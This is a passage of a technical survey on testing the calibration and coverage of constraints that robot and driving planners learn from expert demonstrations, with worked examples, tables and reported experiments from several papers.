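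Suppose three experts have average totals of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2) for two kinds of risky driving. A policy with totals of (2, 1) lies halfway between the last two experts. If the constraint limits a weighted sum of these totals, this policy's sum is the average of theirs, so it can't exceed a limit that both respect. A policy at (3, 1) lies outside the convex hull of the experts' totals. It might be safe, but the real limit could be x/4 + y/2 ≤ 1, which all three experts satisfy and this policy breaks. Lindner and colleagues prove in general that every policy in the hull is safe. They also prove that for any policy outside it, some set of rewards and limits would make the experts optimal and that policy unsafe, so no larger set can guarantee safety.

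The proof of safety requires that the experts obey the limits, that the costs are linear in the chosen features, and that the average totals are exact. The experts need not be optimal, so the sloppy expert who distorted q(a) earlier would cause no error here. If the learner instead estimates the totals from recordings, Lindner and colleagues can still guarantee, with a chosen probability, that a policy exceeds no limit by more than ε. Halving ε requires four times as many recordings from each expert.

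As with the boxes, certifying unvisited states depends on an assumption. If every state has its own feature, every expert's total for b is zero. Any weighted average of those totals is also zero, so no policy in the hull visits b. Coarser features let policies in the hull visit new states, but the certification is valid only if the features capture everything that makes a state dangerous.

In a simulated road intersection, the program learned from cars turning left and right, and then had to drive straight. It stayed safe in these tests, and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. With fewer, the optimizer sometimes failed to find a policy inside the small safe set, and the car used a default policy of standing still before the intersection.

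### What caution cost in the quadrotor maze

Chou and colleagues measured the price of caution in the paper that introduced their belief over constraints. A simulated quadrotor had to fly through a maze with some known obstacles and five uncertain ones. Five demonstrations showed that the uncertain obstacles existed but gave little information about their size. The cost was the sum of squared control inputs, so hard braking and long detours were expensive:

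| Planner | Treatment of unsure space | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe | avoids all of it | 6.29 |
| Optimistic | assumes it is free until the sensor detects an obstacle | 5.51 |
| Belief-based | weighs cost against the probability of being safe | 1.28 |

Guaranteed-safe planning cost almost five times as much as planning with the belief, even though the learner had the right number of boxes. Chou and colleagues note that in other problems the guaranteed-safe set can be tiny or split into disconnected pieces, leaving no path to the goal. They give the example of a robot arm in a cluttered home, where the demonstrations would have to reveal every obstacle before a planner could guarantee a path.

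The difference in cost isn't due to probabilities alone. The belief-based planner had a sensor with a two-metre range and prepared alternative routes in case it found an obstacle, whereas the guaranteed-safe planner followed one fixed path. The sensor wasn't enough by itself to keep the cost low, since the optimistic planner used one too and its cost was 5.51, partly because it explored a likely dead end. The test also favoured the belief-based planner, because the obstacles came from the distribution it assumed.

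The belief-based planner achieved its lower cost without accepting a risk of collision. It entered uncertain space only if it could see that space from an earlier point on its path and could brake without touching any obstacle that might be there. It used worst-case reasoning to avoid crashes and probabilities to choose a route. Bad probabilities would have led to wasted flights and more braking, but not to collisions, as long as the real obstacles were among those considered. Combining the two methods seems better than using either alone, but it requires a sensor that can detect a forbidden state before the robot enters it, and a camera that can detect a wall usually can't detect a rule against entering a room.

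### Obeying every plausible constraint

A planner without such a sensor could obey all the plausible constraints instead of all the possible ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out when using only the plausible theories gives a valid upper bound on the probability of harm. The learner has many theories of the world, each of which predicts the observations and gives a probability that an action causes harm. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps.

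With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for every action at every time. The theories must be countable, meaning they could be numbered in a list. The true theory must be on the list with a prior probability above zero, and α must be smaller than δ times that prior probability. The observations don't have to be independent.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations from a fixed distribution. It uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The bound holds after enough observations, though the theorem doesn't give a number. It also requires that no two theories predict the same observations. Constraints that differ only in b predict the same demonstrations, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

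The bound with α does apply there. In the earlier example with states a and b, after three detours the constraint that forbids only a has a posterior of 0.795, and the one that forbids both has 0.199. If α is 0.1, the learner keeps both constraints and avoids b. If α is 0.25, it keeps only the first and enters b, which is the same mistake as trusting the most likely constraint. More detours wouldn't help, because the second constraint always has a quarter of the probability of the first.

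The prior still determines whether the planner avoids b, but it can be much less precise. With α at 0.1, the planner avoids b for any prior probability of 0.1 or more, so the learner doesn't have to distinguish 0.2 from 0.4, as it would to be calibrated.

This tolerance is hard to maintain in larger problems. Suppose there are 100 cells, each forbidden independently with probability 0.2. A typical constraint forbids 20 of them and has a prior probability of about 2 × 10^−22. For a 95 per cent guarantee, α would have to be below about 10^−23. The learner would then keep almost every constraint that the demonstrations allow, and the planner would again be using the full worst-case set.

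An experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows the same tension. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95 per cent guarantee required α to be below 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the safety check blocked almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the check blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values gave results similar to averaging over the theories, sometimes slightly better or worse. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an unsolved problem.

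### Counting how often the guarantee fails

Anyone who relies on a worst-case set still claims that the true constraint is among those considered, and a tester can check this. The procedure is the one suggested earlier for confidence levels, except that the tester searches the guaranteed-safe set for forbidden states. The coverage is the share of trials in which the search finds none. Coverage is easier to test than calibration in one respect, because a single forbidden state in the safe set shows that the program or one of its assumptions is wrong. The tester can therefore pick the hardest constraints instead of drawing them from a prior. A clean record is weaker evidence, since even with no failures in 100 independent trials, the real failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent.

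The search is trivial for CoCoRL because a linear cost always reaches its highest value over the hull at one of the experts' points, so the tester needs to check only those points against the true limits. Lindner and colleagues tested the chosen policies instead. In 10-by-10 grids with randomly placed goals, costs and limits, CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe across 100 random seeds. The quadrotor maze can't provide a coverage figure, because every test constraint came from the consistent set.

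Bengio and colleagues counted how often their bound held over 10,000 episodes in which the agent acted at random. For larger values of α, it held much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave a bound that was too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions. Overall coverage can therefore mislead, as a pooled calibration error can, so testers should report coverage separately for the dangerous cases. They should also report the size of the safe set, because an empty set never contains an unsafe action.

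A planner can do without calibrated probabilities when the guaranteed-safe set contains a path whose cost is only slightly higher than the alternatives'. Otherwise, the planner has to decide whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose a robot without a sensor faces the two path costs from the maze, 6.29 for the safe path and 1.28 for a path through unsure space, and a collision would add 100. The risky path is better only if its probability of collision is below 5 per cent, and the two sets can't show whether it is. The guarantee also depends on how often real sites contain an obstacle outside the assumed family. If 5 per cent of them do, the guarantee may fail at all of those sites, however carefully the program computed its sets.

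## Which constraints the frequency should be counted over

Every frequency in a calibration test depends on which sites the tester counts, as does the share of real sites that contain an obstacle outside the assumed family. A test can count over constraints drawn from the learner's prior or over constraints chosen by a benchmark's designer. A planner working in real buildings meets whatever constraints those buildings have, and usually nobody has a list of them.

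Let G be the population of constraints that the tester counts over. The calibration condition then reads

P_G(s is forbidden | q(s) = p) = p.

The same learner can meet this condition for one G and fail it for another. An exact posterior is guaranteed to meet it only when G is the prior. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* proves the same for interval estimates.

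Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, give a concrete example of G from epidemiology. They imagine a laboratory that studies one pair of exposure and disease after another, and ask what share of its reported intervals contain the truth. The equivalent for constraints is a company that installs the same robot at many sites. States like b might be forbidden half the time in its warehouses and a tenth of the time in its hospitals, so a claim that q(b) is calibrated means little unless we say which sites it covers.

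### A wrong base rate at a and at b

In the route example, the learner assigns prior probability 0.2 to a being forbidden and 0.2 to b being forbidden. Suppose that at the sites where the planner works, each is actually forbidden half the time, still independently, and that the learner's model of the expert is correct.

| Detours seen | Learner's q(a) | Real frequency at a | Error at a | Error at b |
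|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.677 | 0.893 | 0.216 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.946 | 0.986 | 0.040 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.005 | 0.300 |

The learner starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a is forbidden, when the correct odds are 1 to 1. Each detour multiplies both odds by 8.4, so the learner's odds stay too low by a factor of four. But once both odds are large, both probabilities are close to 1 and the factor hardly matters. At b, no detour multiplies the odds, so the whole error remains.

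Pooling hides this. Take a site with 100 states, of which the demonstrations visit 90, and let five of the others be like a and five like b. After three detours around each state like a, the average error over the site is

(90 × 0 + 5 × 0.005 + 5 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.015.

Over the five states like b, the figure is 0.3, twenty times the pooled figure. More demonstrations make the pooled figure more misleading, because it has improved from 0.026 after one detour while nothing has changed at b.

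The result at b holds more generally. Let z be 1 if the constraint forbids b and 0 otherwise, and let R be the rest of the constraint. If the demonstrations are equally likely whatever z is, and the prior treats z and R as independent, Bayes' rule gives

P(z = 1 | D) = P(z = 1) Σ P(D | R) P(R) / Σ P(D | R) P(R) = P(z = 1).

If z and R are also independent in G, then by the same calculation the real frequency of z = 1 given the demonstrations equals its base rate in G. The calibration error at b is therefore the error in the prior.

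### When the prior links states

Forbidden states often come in groups, such as the cells of one room, and many priors reflect this. Suppose the learner assumes that b is forbidden with probability 0.8 if a is forbidden, and 0.05 if a is allowed. The prior probability that b is forbidden is still 0.2, but three detours around a now raise q(b) to 0.795.

If real sites have the same link, it can repair a wrong base rate. When a is really forbidden half of the time, the error at b starts at 0.225 and falls to 0.004 after three detours. But the link itself can be wrong. In the next table, a and b are each forbidden 20 per cent of the time in every row, so all the base rates are right:

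| Learner's prior | Real sites | q(b) after three detours | Real frequency at b | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | Linked | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0 |
| Linked | Independent | 0.795 | 0.200 | 0.595 |
| Independent | Linked | 0.200 | 0.795 | 0.595 |
| Independent | Independent | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |

A learner that assumes a link where none exists gets worse with more demonstrations. Its error at b is zero at the start, 0.358 after one detour and 0.595 after three. A learner that omits a real link is harder to detect. Over all sites, b is forbidden 20 per cent of the time, which exactly matches the learner's probability, so the error appears only if the tester scores the sites with detours separately.

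When the forbidden region is a box, the prior over its size creates the link. Chou and colleagues planned paths around a box after a demonstration had revealed its left, right and bottom edges but not its top. A prior proportional to the box's volume gave more conservative paths than a uniform prior. For the earlier obstacle, whose bottom is at height 1 and whose top lies between 2 and 5, switching from the uniform prior to the volume prior raises q(s) from 0.67 to 0.80 at height 3 and from 0.17 to 0.25 at height 4.5. Both priors fit the demonstration equally well, and each would pass a simulation that drew its constraints from that prior.

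### An obstacle that no box could explain

A prior can also give the real constraint zero probability. This happened in an experiment by Chou and colleagues, where a simulated seven-joint arm had to move from below a shelf to above it. Two demonstrations had partly revealed the shelf, which the learner represented as a single box with six parameters. The planner sampled 100 possible boxes from the belief and swung the arm around the uncertain area. On the way, the arm hit an object on the lower shelf, which the model did not include.

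The sensors showed only that some point at the end of the arm had touched something. The program recorded 300 candidate points, at least one of which had to be forbidden, along with points the arm had already passed through safely. No single box could fit the demonstrations and the safe points and also explain the collision, so the one-box belief based on those demonstrations and safe points gave all 300 candidates zero probability of being forbidden. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so the program had to change the family. It added a second box, which doubled the number of parameters to 12, and computed a new belief. The arm then kept further away from the shelf and reached its goal.

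The total movement was 8.19 radians, against 18.24 for a planner that had neither the demonstrations nor the assumption of boxes. So a wrong family can still be useful if the program detects the contradiction and repairs it. But the arm had to hit something first, so errors in states it never enters would go undetected. The object's position also helped. If it had stood right against the shelf, one larger box might have covered both, and the program would not have needed to add another. The repaired belief has the same weakness as the original, since it gives no probability to a third obstacle away from the other two.

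### Crossing the generator with the prior

A tester can look for all of these errors by keeping the learner's prior fixed and changing the constraint generator, the procedure that draws the test constraints:

| Test constraints | Example | What a new error would point to |
|---|---|---|
| From the learner's own prior | Each state forbidden with probability 0.2 | A mistake in the computation |
| Same family, different density | Each state forbidden with probability 0.5 | A wrong base rate that the evidence doesn't correct |
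| Same density, different shapes | Whole rooms instead of scattered cells | A wrong link between states |
| Outside the family | Two boxes for a one-box learner | Real constraints with a prior probability of zero |

The tester should run the matched test first, because a programming mistake would probably cause errors under the other generators too. The tester should also repeat each test with different priors to see whether a weak result comes from one badly chosen prior or from the method.

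If the tester knows the new population, the earlier correction for an even split also works for a change in density. It raises q(b) from 0.2 to 0.5, and q(a) after one detour from 0.677 to 0.893. This kind of correction cannot raise the probability of a constraint whose prior probability is zero.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division to explain more generally where errors come from. The paper studies neural networks that learn, from simulated datasets, to imitate Bayesian inference under a chosen prior. It divides a network's error on real tasks into three sources: too little data, imperfect imitation of the exact Bayesian answer, and a prior that doesn't match the real tasks. The last source includes tasks that the prior can't produce and tasks that it produces in the wrong proportions. Wrong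 proportions do harm only if the tasks on which the network does badly are more common in reality than under the prior. The table for a and b shows why, since the same wrong base rate does almost no harm at a after three detours. The paper leaves measuring the prior's contribution as an open problem.

Their results also complicate crossed tests. The networks imitated exact inference very well overall, but the remaining errors were concentrated in settings that were rare under the training distribution. A new generator can produce more of those settings, so the computation may get worse at the same time as the prior stops matching. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, a 2026 paper on a similar kind of network, nominal 90 per cent intervals contained the truth 87.5 per cent of the time on problems within the training ranges, but only 57 per cent of the time for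 larger datasets and 74 per cent for problems with more dimensions. To tell the two causes apart, a tester could use an environment small enough to compute the exact posterior under the learner's own prior. If the program agrees with that posterior and is still miscalibrated, the computation is not the cause.

The output of programs of this type may not show when a case falls outside what they were trained on. *Amortized Inference for Sampling Distributions Where the Bootstrap Fails* (2026) reports intervals that are calibrated over the training prior but "confidently wrong" under certain shifts outside it, and describes detecting such cases as an unsolved problem.

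### An expert who avoids a state out of habit

The tester can vary the simulated expert as well as the constraint. Suppose one expert in ten always takes the detour out of habit, even when a is allowed, and the learner doesn't account for this. With the correct prior of 0.2, a is forbidden in 55 per cent of the cases with one detour, but the learner gives a probability of 68 per cent. After three detours by the same expert, the real figure is 71 per cent and the learner gives 99. Further detours by that expert can't raise the real figure above 71.4 per cent, because a habitual expert takes the detour every time, whether or not a is forbidden.

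This pattern helps identify the fault. If the base rate is wrong, the error at state a shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, while the error at state b stays the same. If the fault is a habit, the error at a grows, and the habit causes no error at b if the prior treats the two states as independent.

Liu and colleagues tested a different fault in the expert by adding random actions that broke the constraint. In the half-cheetah environment, they used demonstration sets in which 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the trajectories contained a violation. As this share rose, the learned policies broke the constraint more often and earned less reward, and even the most robust method did much worse at 80 per cent. They measured policies, so their results don't show how much the learned constraint probabilities changed.

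### What happened when researchers changed the prior or the population

Gustafson and Greenland ran crossed tests of this kind on a problem much like b. A survey asks a yes-or-no question, and some people don't answer. The aim is to estimate the share of the whole population who would say yes. The estimate depends on a number γ, which measures how much the non-responders differ from the responders on a log-odds scale. The survey contains no information about γ, so the analysis has to rely on a prior, which they made uniform from −2 to 2. They then drew the true γ from five different distributions and simulated 10,000 surveys of 500 people for each:

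| Where the true γ came from | 95% intervals containing the truth | 80% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −2 to 2, like the prior | 95% | 80% |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 100% | 98% |
| Uniform from −1 to 3 | 84% | 69% |
| Uniform from −3 to 3 | 80% | 59% |
| Always 2 | 71% | 31% |

The intervals contained the true value at the stated rate when the prior matched, more often than that when the true values varied less than the prior allowed, and much less often in the other three rows. The survey answers have the same distribution in every row, so no analysis of them could have shown which row applied. A constraint learner has the same problem when two populations differ only in states like b.

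They found much smaller effects where the data were informative. In one example, every study directly measured the effect of interest, and the 95 per cent intervals from seven wrong priors contained the truth between 89.8 and 97.3 per cent of the time. In another, the data didn't measure the error rates of a medical classification but did rule out some values for them, and four wrong priors gave coverage between 87 and 95 per cent. These cases resemble state a and the linked version of b, but the comparison is loose because the priors were not equally wrong in the three examples.

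Limits that the data determine are less sensitive to the prior. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) considers another survey with about 30 per cent of the answers missing, where the true share could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. Across 500 simulations for each of several priors, estimates of this range remained reliable. The data don't show where in the range the share lies, just as demonstrations can establish that a state is unsure but not how probable it is that the state is forbidden.

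In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) varied a prior that the expert's demonstrations could not correct, though the prior was about rewards rather than constraints. Their expert knows which of two doors hides a tiger and goes straight to the treasure behind the other. The learner doesn't know and should listen at the doors first, but the expert never demonstrates listening. Vuorio and colleagues therefore added a prior for the value of listening. When they set this value as high as the treasure's, the agent listened forever. When they set it lower, the agent listened less and found the treasure less often. In a larger maze, a middle range of values led to about as much exploration as a reward designed by hand. A range of priors can therefore produce similar behaviour, even though a calibrated probability has only one correct value.

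### Whether any generator can stand for the world

One objection to crossed tests is that the tester invents every generator, just as Liu and colleagues chose their own highway limits. Adding four more invented populations doesn't sample a real one, so a learner that passes on all five could still fail at the next warehouse.

Gustafson and Greenland accept that nobody knows the real population, but recommend crossed tests anyway. They advise starting with a prior broad enough to include the range of informed opinion, then simulating from several populations that differ somewhat from that prior. If coverage hardly falls, there is reason to think the method is roughly calibrated. If it falls a lot, the analyst should revise the model.

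They tried this on a study of lung cancer among 4,626 workers exposed to silica dust, whose smoking habits nobody had recorded. The prior for smoking came from a small sample of workers and a large national survey. Under eight altered populations, 95 per cent intervals contained the true value between 92.0 and 95.2 per cent of the time, so moderate errors in the prior would have done little damage. This result depends on the size of the alterations, which shifted the assumed effects of smoking by one prior standard deviation and doubled the uncertainty about how common smoking was. Those sizes seem reasonable when the prior rests on real surveys, but a designer who guessed 0.2 for state b has no comparable basis for deciding how wrong the guess might be.

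For constraints, the value of crossed tests depends on the type of state. At state a, they can show that three demonstrations are enough to make the choice of base rate unimportant, which is useful to know before anyone has surveyed a real site. They can also show that a link between states works under one arrangement of obstacles but fails under another.

The probability at b isn't robust to the choice of generator. If one generator forbids b 10 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, no single probability is right for both. The best compromise is 0.3, which is off by 0.2 for each. The size of that error depends on how far apart the tester set the two rates, so it is little use for judging the learner.

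The planner's decision at b can still be the same whichever rate is right. With the earlier threshold of 0.05, it should refuse to enter b at any rate from 0.1 to 0.5. If the plausible rates run from 0.01 to 0.5, the decision depends on the rate in the real population, and someone has to inspect real sites to estimate it. Even a small inspection would help. If inspectors checked one randomly chosen state like b at each of 40 real sites and found 20 forbidden, the 95 per cent interval for the rate would be about 0.35 to 0.65, enough to reject a prior of 0.2.

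Inspections at earlier sites can also improve the prior for new ones. In a simple model by Gustafson and Greenland, a prior centred three standard deviations from the real average gave coverage below 80 per cent in the first study, but coverage quickly approached 95 per cent as results from other studies accumulated. Those studies had measured the quantity itself, so improving the prior for b in the same way would take more inspections rather than more demonstrations.

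## What counts as forbidden, and for a state or a path

Inspecting a real site produces useful labels only if the inspector knows what counts as forbidden. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) down a narrow lane that ends at a wall. On a dry road it can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. At 20 m from the wall, the car hasn't hit anything, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. An inspector could reasonably mark this state as either allowed or forbidden.

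### The wall and the braking distance

Control engineers call the states where a violation has already happened the failure set. The backward reachable tube contains those states and every state from which no action can prevent a violation. The tube depends on how the car moves. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop:

| Distance from the wall at 20 m/s | In the failure set | In the tube, dry road | In the tube, wet road |
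|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | yes | yes | yes |
| 20 m | no | yes | yes |
| 40 m | no | no | yes |
| 60 m | no | no | no |

The choice of label can reverse the result of a calibration test. Suppose the barrier is either a wall or a curtain that cars may drive through, and the learner gives a probability of 0.9 that it is a wall. The learner therefore gives a probability of 0.9 that the state 20 m away is forbidden. If 900 of 1,000 such barriers are walls, that probability is exactly right when the label is the dry-road tube. It is too high by 0.9 when the label is the failure set, because none of the 1,000 states is then forbidden.

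Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint learners recover the tube. An expert who avoids the wall also stays out of the tube, because entering it would lead to the wall. Since the wall is part of the tube, the best policies are the same whether the constraint forbids the wall or the whole tube. If trajectories run long enough to include the crash, the demonstrations are equally likely under both constraints, so by Bayes' rule more demonstrations from the same car don't change the prior odds between the two.

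Qadri and colleagues also prove that an ideal learner would mark exactly the tube. The learner starts with no constraint, trains a policy that visits every state at least occasionally, and then trains a classifier to tell that policy's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier scores each state by the logarithm of the ratio of how often the policy visits it to how often the expert does. This score is infinite wherever the expert never goes. If the expert visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, the states with infinite scores are exactly those in the tube.

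That last condition excludes states like b, since every allowed state is then demonstrated. With ordinary demonstrations, the same classifier would also give an infinite score to an allowed state that no demonstration reached. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee and suggest combining demonstrations of many tasks.

In their experiment, two simulated cars had to get around a circular obstacle of radius 1. Both had a basic speed of 0.6, and a disturbance could push them at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car could change its speed by 1.5, so it could reverse at 0.9 and back away from the obstacle against the strongest push. The other could change its speed by only 0.7 and reverse at 0.1. Both the computed tube and the region that the learner inferred from about 200 demonstrations were larger for the less agile car. Each inferred region resembled the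 corresponding tube, and Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to places that the experts rarely covered. They drew the regions by thresholding a score that ran from −1 to 1, so the experiment tested the shape of the forbidden region and not the calibration of any probability.

A constraint learned from one car can therefore be wrong for another. If the experts drove on the wet road, the learner forbids the state at 40 m, which is needlessly cautious on a dry road. If they drove on the dry road, the learner allows that state, although a car on the wet road is bound to crash from there. A planner that checks only the next state would make this mistake. A planner that looks ahead would predict that the car, even braking as hard as it can, enters the learned region 10 m from the wall. It would therefore start braking at 50 m, as it would if it were given the wall's position. Qadri and colleagues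 warn that a constraint from a moderately agile system makes a less agile one too cautious, but that doesn't happen here. It shouldn't happen in any case where the more agile system can do everything the less agile one can, because a state from which the more agile system is bound to fail is then one from which the less agile system is too.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review, describes safety as staying in a set of states from which the constraints can be satisfied at all future times. A planner that judges one state at a time needs probabilities for its own vehicle's tube, the states from which that vehicle cannot avoid violating a constraint. A planner that plans all the way to a safe stop can use probabilities for the failure set, the states that violate a constraint themselves. In a simulation, the tester knows the constraint and the dynamics, so scoring the learner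 against both the tube and the failure set takes little work.

Constraints learned from one robot sometimes work on another. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that constraints learned from a four-legged robot let two other robots, one with a different body and one with two disabled legs, perform as well as an expert. Qadri and colleagues point out that researchers often use agile systems, for which the tube and the failure set are almost the same.

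To recover the failure set from less agile systems, they suggest learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. For the dry and wet roads, this leaves the 25 m zone, which is closer to the wall but still not the wall.

A learner can find the obstacle directly if it knows the action the expert planned as well as the one it took. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, study robots with a safety filter that corrects a planned action when it would bring the robot too close to an obstacle too fast. The filter uses a safety value, the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus its squared radius, which may fall by at most a fixed fraction in each step. If the radius is 1 m and the fraction is a quarter, a robot 3 m from the centre has a safety value of 8, so the next value must be at least 6, which keeps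 the robot at least about 2.65 m from the centre. An observer who sees both actions can get the obstacle's direction from the correction and then solve for its distance. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the solution is unique for round obstacles and a robot that can move in every direction. Ordinary demonstrations don't show the planned action, so the learner has to rely on its model of the expert. Zhang and colleagues fit the dynamics separately from the constraint for a similar reason, and analyse how errors in the fitted dynamics affect the constraint they recover.

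### Limits on an average, and disagreement about safety

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) describes how to learn limits that apply to an average. In its example, a hard limit of 3 units of energy would apply to every trajectory, while a soft limit of 3 lets an expert use 2 units on half of all trajectories and 4 on the rest. Under the soft limit, a trajectory that uses 4 units isn't forbidden, and neither is any state on it.

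Gaurav and colleagues note that rescaling the costs and the limit together changes nothing, so the cost the learner assigns to a state isn't a probability. The limit rules out policies, and a Bayesian learner can give the probability that a policy exceeds it by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the constraints the policy would break. To check these probabilities, the tester would choose policies without looking at the true constraint, then compute each policy's average cost under it. If the probabilities are right, one in five of the policies rated 0.2 should exceed the limit.

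*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* treats soft constraints as penalties and converts each penalty into a "probability" that a move is forbidden:

sigmoid((penalty − σ) / σ),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and σ measures the spread of the rewards. A penalty of zero becomes 0.27 and a penalty of σ becomes 0.50. The "true" probabilities in the paper's tests come from applying the same formula to the true penalties, so they aren't frequencies of anything. A better test would ask the learner for a 90 per cent interval for each penalty and count how often the true penalty lies inside it. The test should include penalties that the learner missed. The paper counts only false alarms, on the grounds that demonstrations may contain little information about blocked states that no reasonable path approaches. Those are states like b.

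People can also disagree about what is safe. If the learner predicts a share of approval, as in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a value of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of people would call the trajectory safe, not that it has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. The yes-or-no labels in that paper's calibration test suited robots with exact limits, but for a lane change that divides opinion, scoring against such labels would penalize a correct prediction.

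Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on a language task in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. For each of about 1,500 pairs of sentences, 100 people judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A predictor that reported the exact vote shares had an ECE of 0.25 against the majority's answers, worse than a language model's 0.14. The predictor's most likely answer always matched the majority's, so it was 100 per cent accurate, but its confidence was lower because people disagreed. A standard recalibration reduced the language model's ECE to 0.03, but its average distance from the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Baan and colleagues recommend comparing predicted and observed shares case by case.

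Recalibrating to majority labels can worsen calibration against individual people's answers. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, constructed an example in which people split 70 to 30 on one group of cases. Recalibration lowered the ECE against majority labels from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent, but raised it from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent against the answers of randomly chosen people. They also found that recalibrating with one person's answer per case worked about as well as using the full vote shares.

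A tester could likewise ask one random person about each trajectory. Of the trajectories the learner rates 0.7, 70 per cent should get the answer "safe". But the learner would also pass if everyone agreed that 70 of every 100 trajectories were safe and the other 30 were not. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs to ask two people about each trajectory. Both will answer "safe" 49 per cent of the time if opinion is split 70 to 30 on every trajectory, and 70 per cent of the time if everyone agrees. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point about image labels. Predicting one label doesn't distinguish real ambiguity from a lack of data, but jointly predicting two labels of the same image can.

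With a larger panel, the tester could also check the confidence levels. At a setting of 70 per cent, for at least 70 per cent of trajectories, the measured share of the panel that approves should be at least as high as the learner's cautious value.

### Bans and penalties that differ only after transfer

Distinguishing a penalty from a ban may seem unnecessary if a penalty can explain everything a ban explains. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare learning a constraint with learning a correction to the reward. They prove a bound on the number of samples needed that is smaller for the correction by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With γ at 0.9, the factor is 100.

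But the correction can fail in a new environment, because a change in the rewards can outweigh a penalty but not a ban, as in the earlier example with a penalty of 1.5. Yue and colleagues tested both approaches on four small grids. In the new versions, random moves were twice as common, and the reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. Policies trained with the learned corrections entered forbidden cells, while the costs of policies trained with the learned constraints fell to zero.

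The guarantee behind this result covers only actions that would have earned more than the expert's in both the old environment and the new one. State a could qualify, but b doesn't, because no useful route led there in training. Under Yue and colleagues' definition, a valid constraint adds no cost to an action that the expert skipped if it offered no extra reward. It therefore allows b by default, even if a new task puts b on the best route. The guarantee also applies only to hard constraints. If the constraint instead limits an average cost, new dynamics can offset the learned costs too, although changes in the reward can't.

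Limits on an average also make learned rewards unreliable. Suppose the expert in the energy example alternates between a fast route that uses 4 units and a slow one that uses 2. Any reward that makes this mixture optimal must value the two routes equally, so always taking the fast route is also optimal, even though it uses 4 units on average. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some problems, every reward that could explain the expert also permits an unsafe optimal policy. They also show that a single penalty shared by several tasks may not exist, even when the learner knows the rewards.

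The learner's probabilities can be miscalibrated if it counts penalized states as forbidden. Suppose that at real sites, state a is forbidden 14 per cent of the time, carries a penalty of 10 another 6 per cent of the time, and can otherwise be entered without penalty. The learner considers only bans and gives them a prior probability of 0.2. After three detours it computes q(a) = 0.993, but only 70 per cent of such states are forbidden. More detours don't help, because an expert facing a penalty of 10 takes the detour more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A tester who labelled states by whether the expert avoids them would miss the error. The tester has to label them by the rule itself, or increase the reward that lies beyond a until the expert would enter a despite a penalty but not despite a ban.

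### From single states to whole paths

Planners choose paths, and a path breaks the constraint if any state on it is forbidden. For a path ξ, the probability of this is

r(ξ) = Σ P(C | D), summed over every C that forbids at least one state on ξ.

The individual q(s) are not enough to calculate it. Here are four ways that ten cells could each have a correct probability of 0.1:

| Relation between the ten cells | Risk of the path |
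|---|---|
| All forbidden or all allowed | 0.10 |
| Two independent groups of five, each all forbidden or all allowed | 0.19 |
| All independent | 0.65 |
| Exactly one forbidden | 1.00 |

A learner can have zero calibration error on states and still be dangerous if it assumes the first row when the third or the last is true. If its planner accepts path risks of up to 0.2, it takes the path, and if the cells are really independent, it breaks the constraint 65 per cent of the time. The quadrotor planner described earlier avoided this problem by computing the risk of each plan as a whole.

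Independence between states is a poor default, because the demonstrations link them. In the earlier example of a short route with two states, the chance that the route was safe after three detours was 0.3 per cent, but assuming independence gave about 20 per cent.

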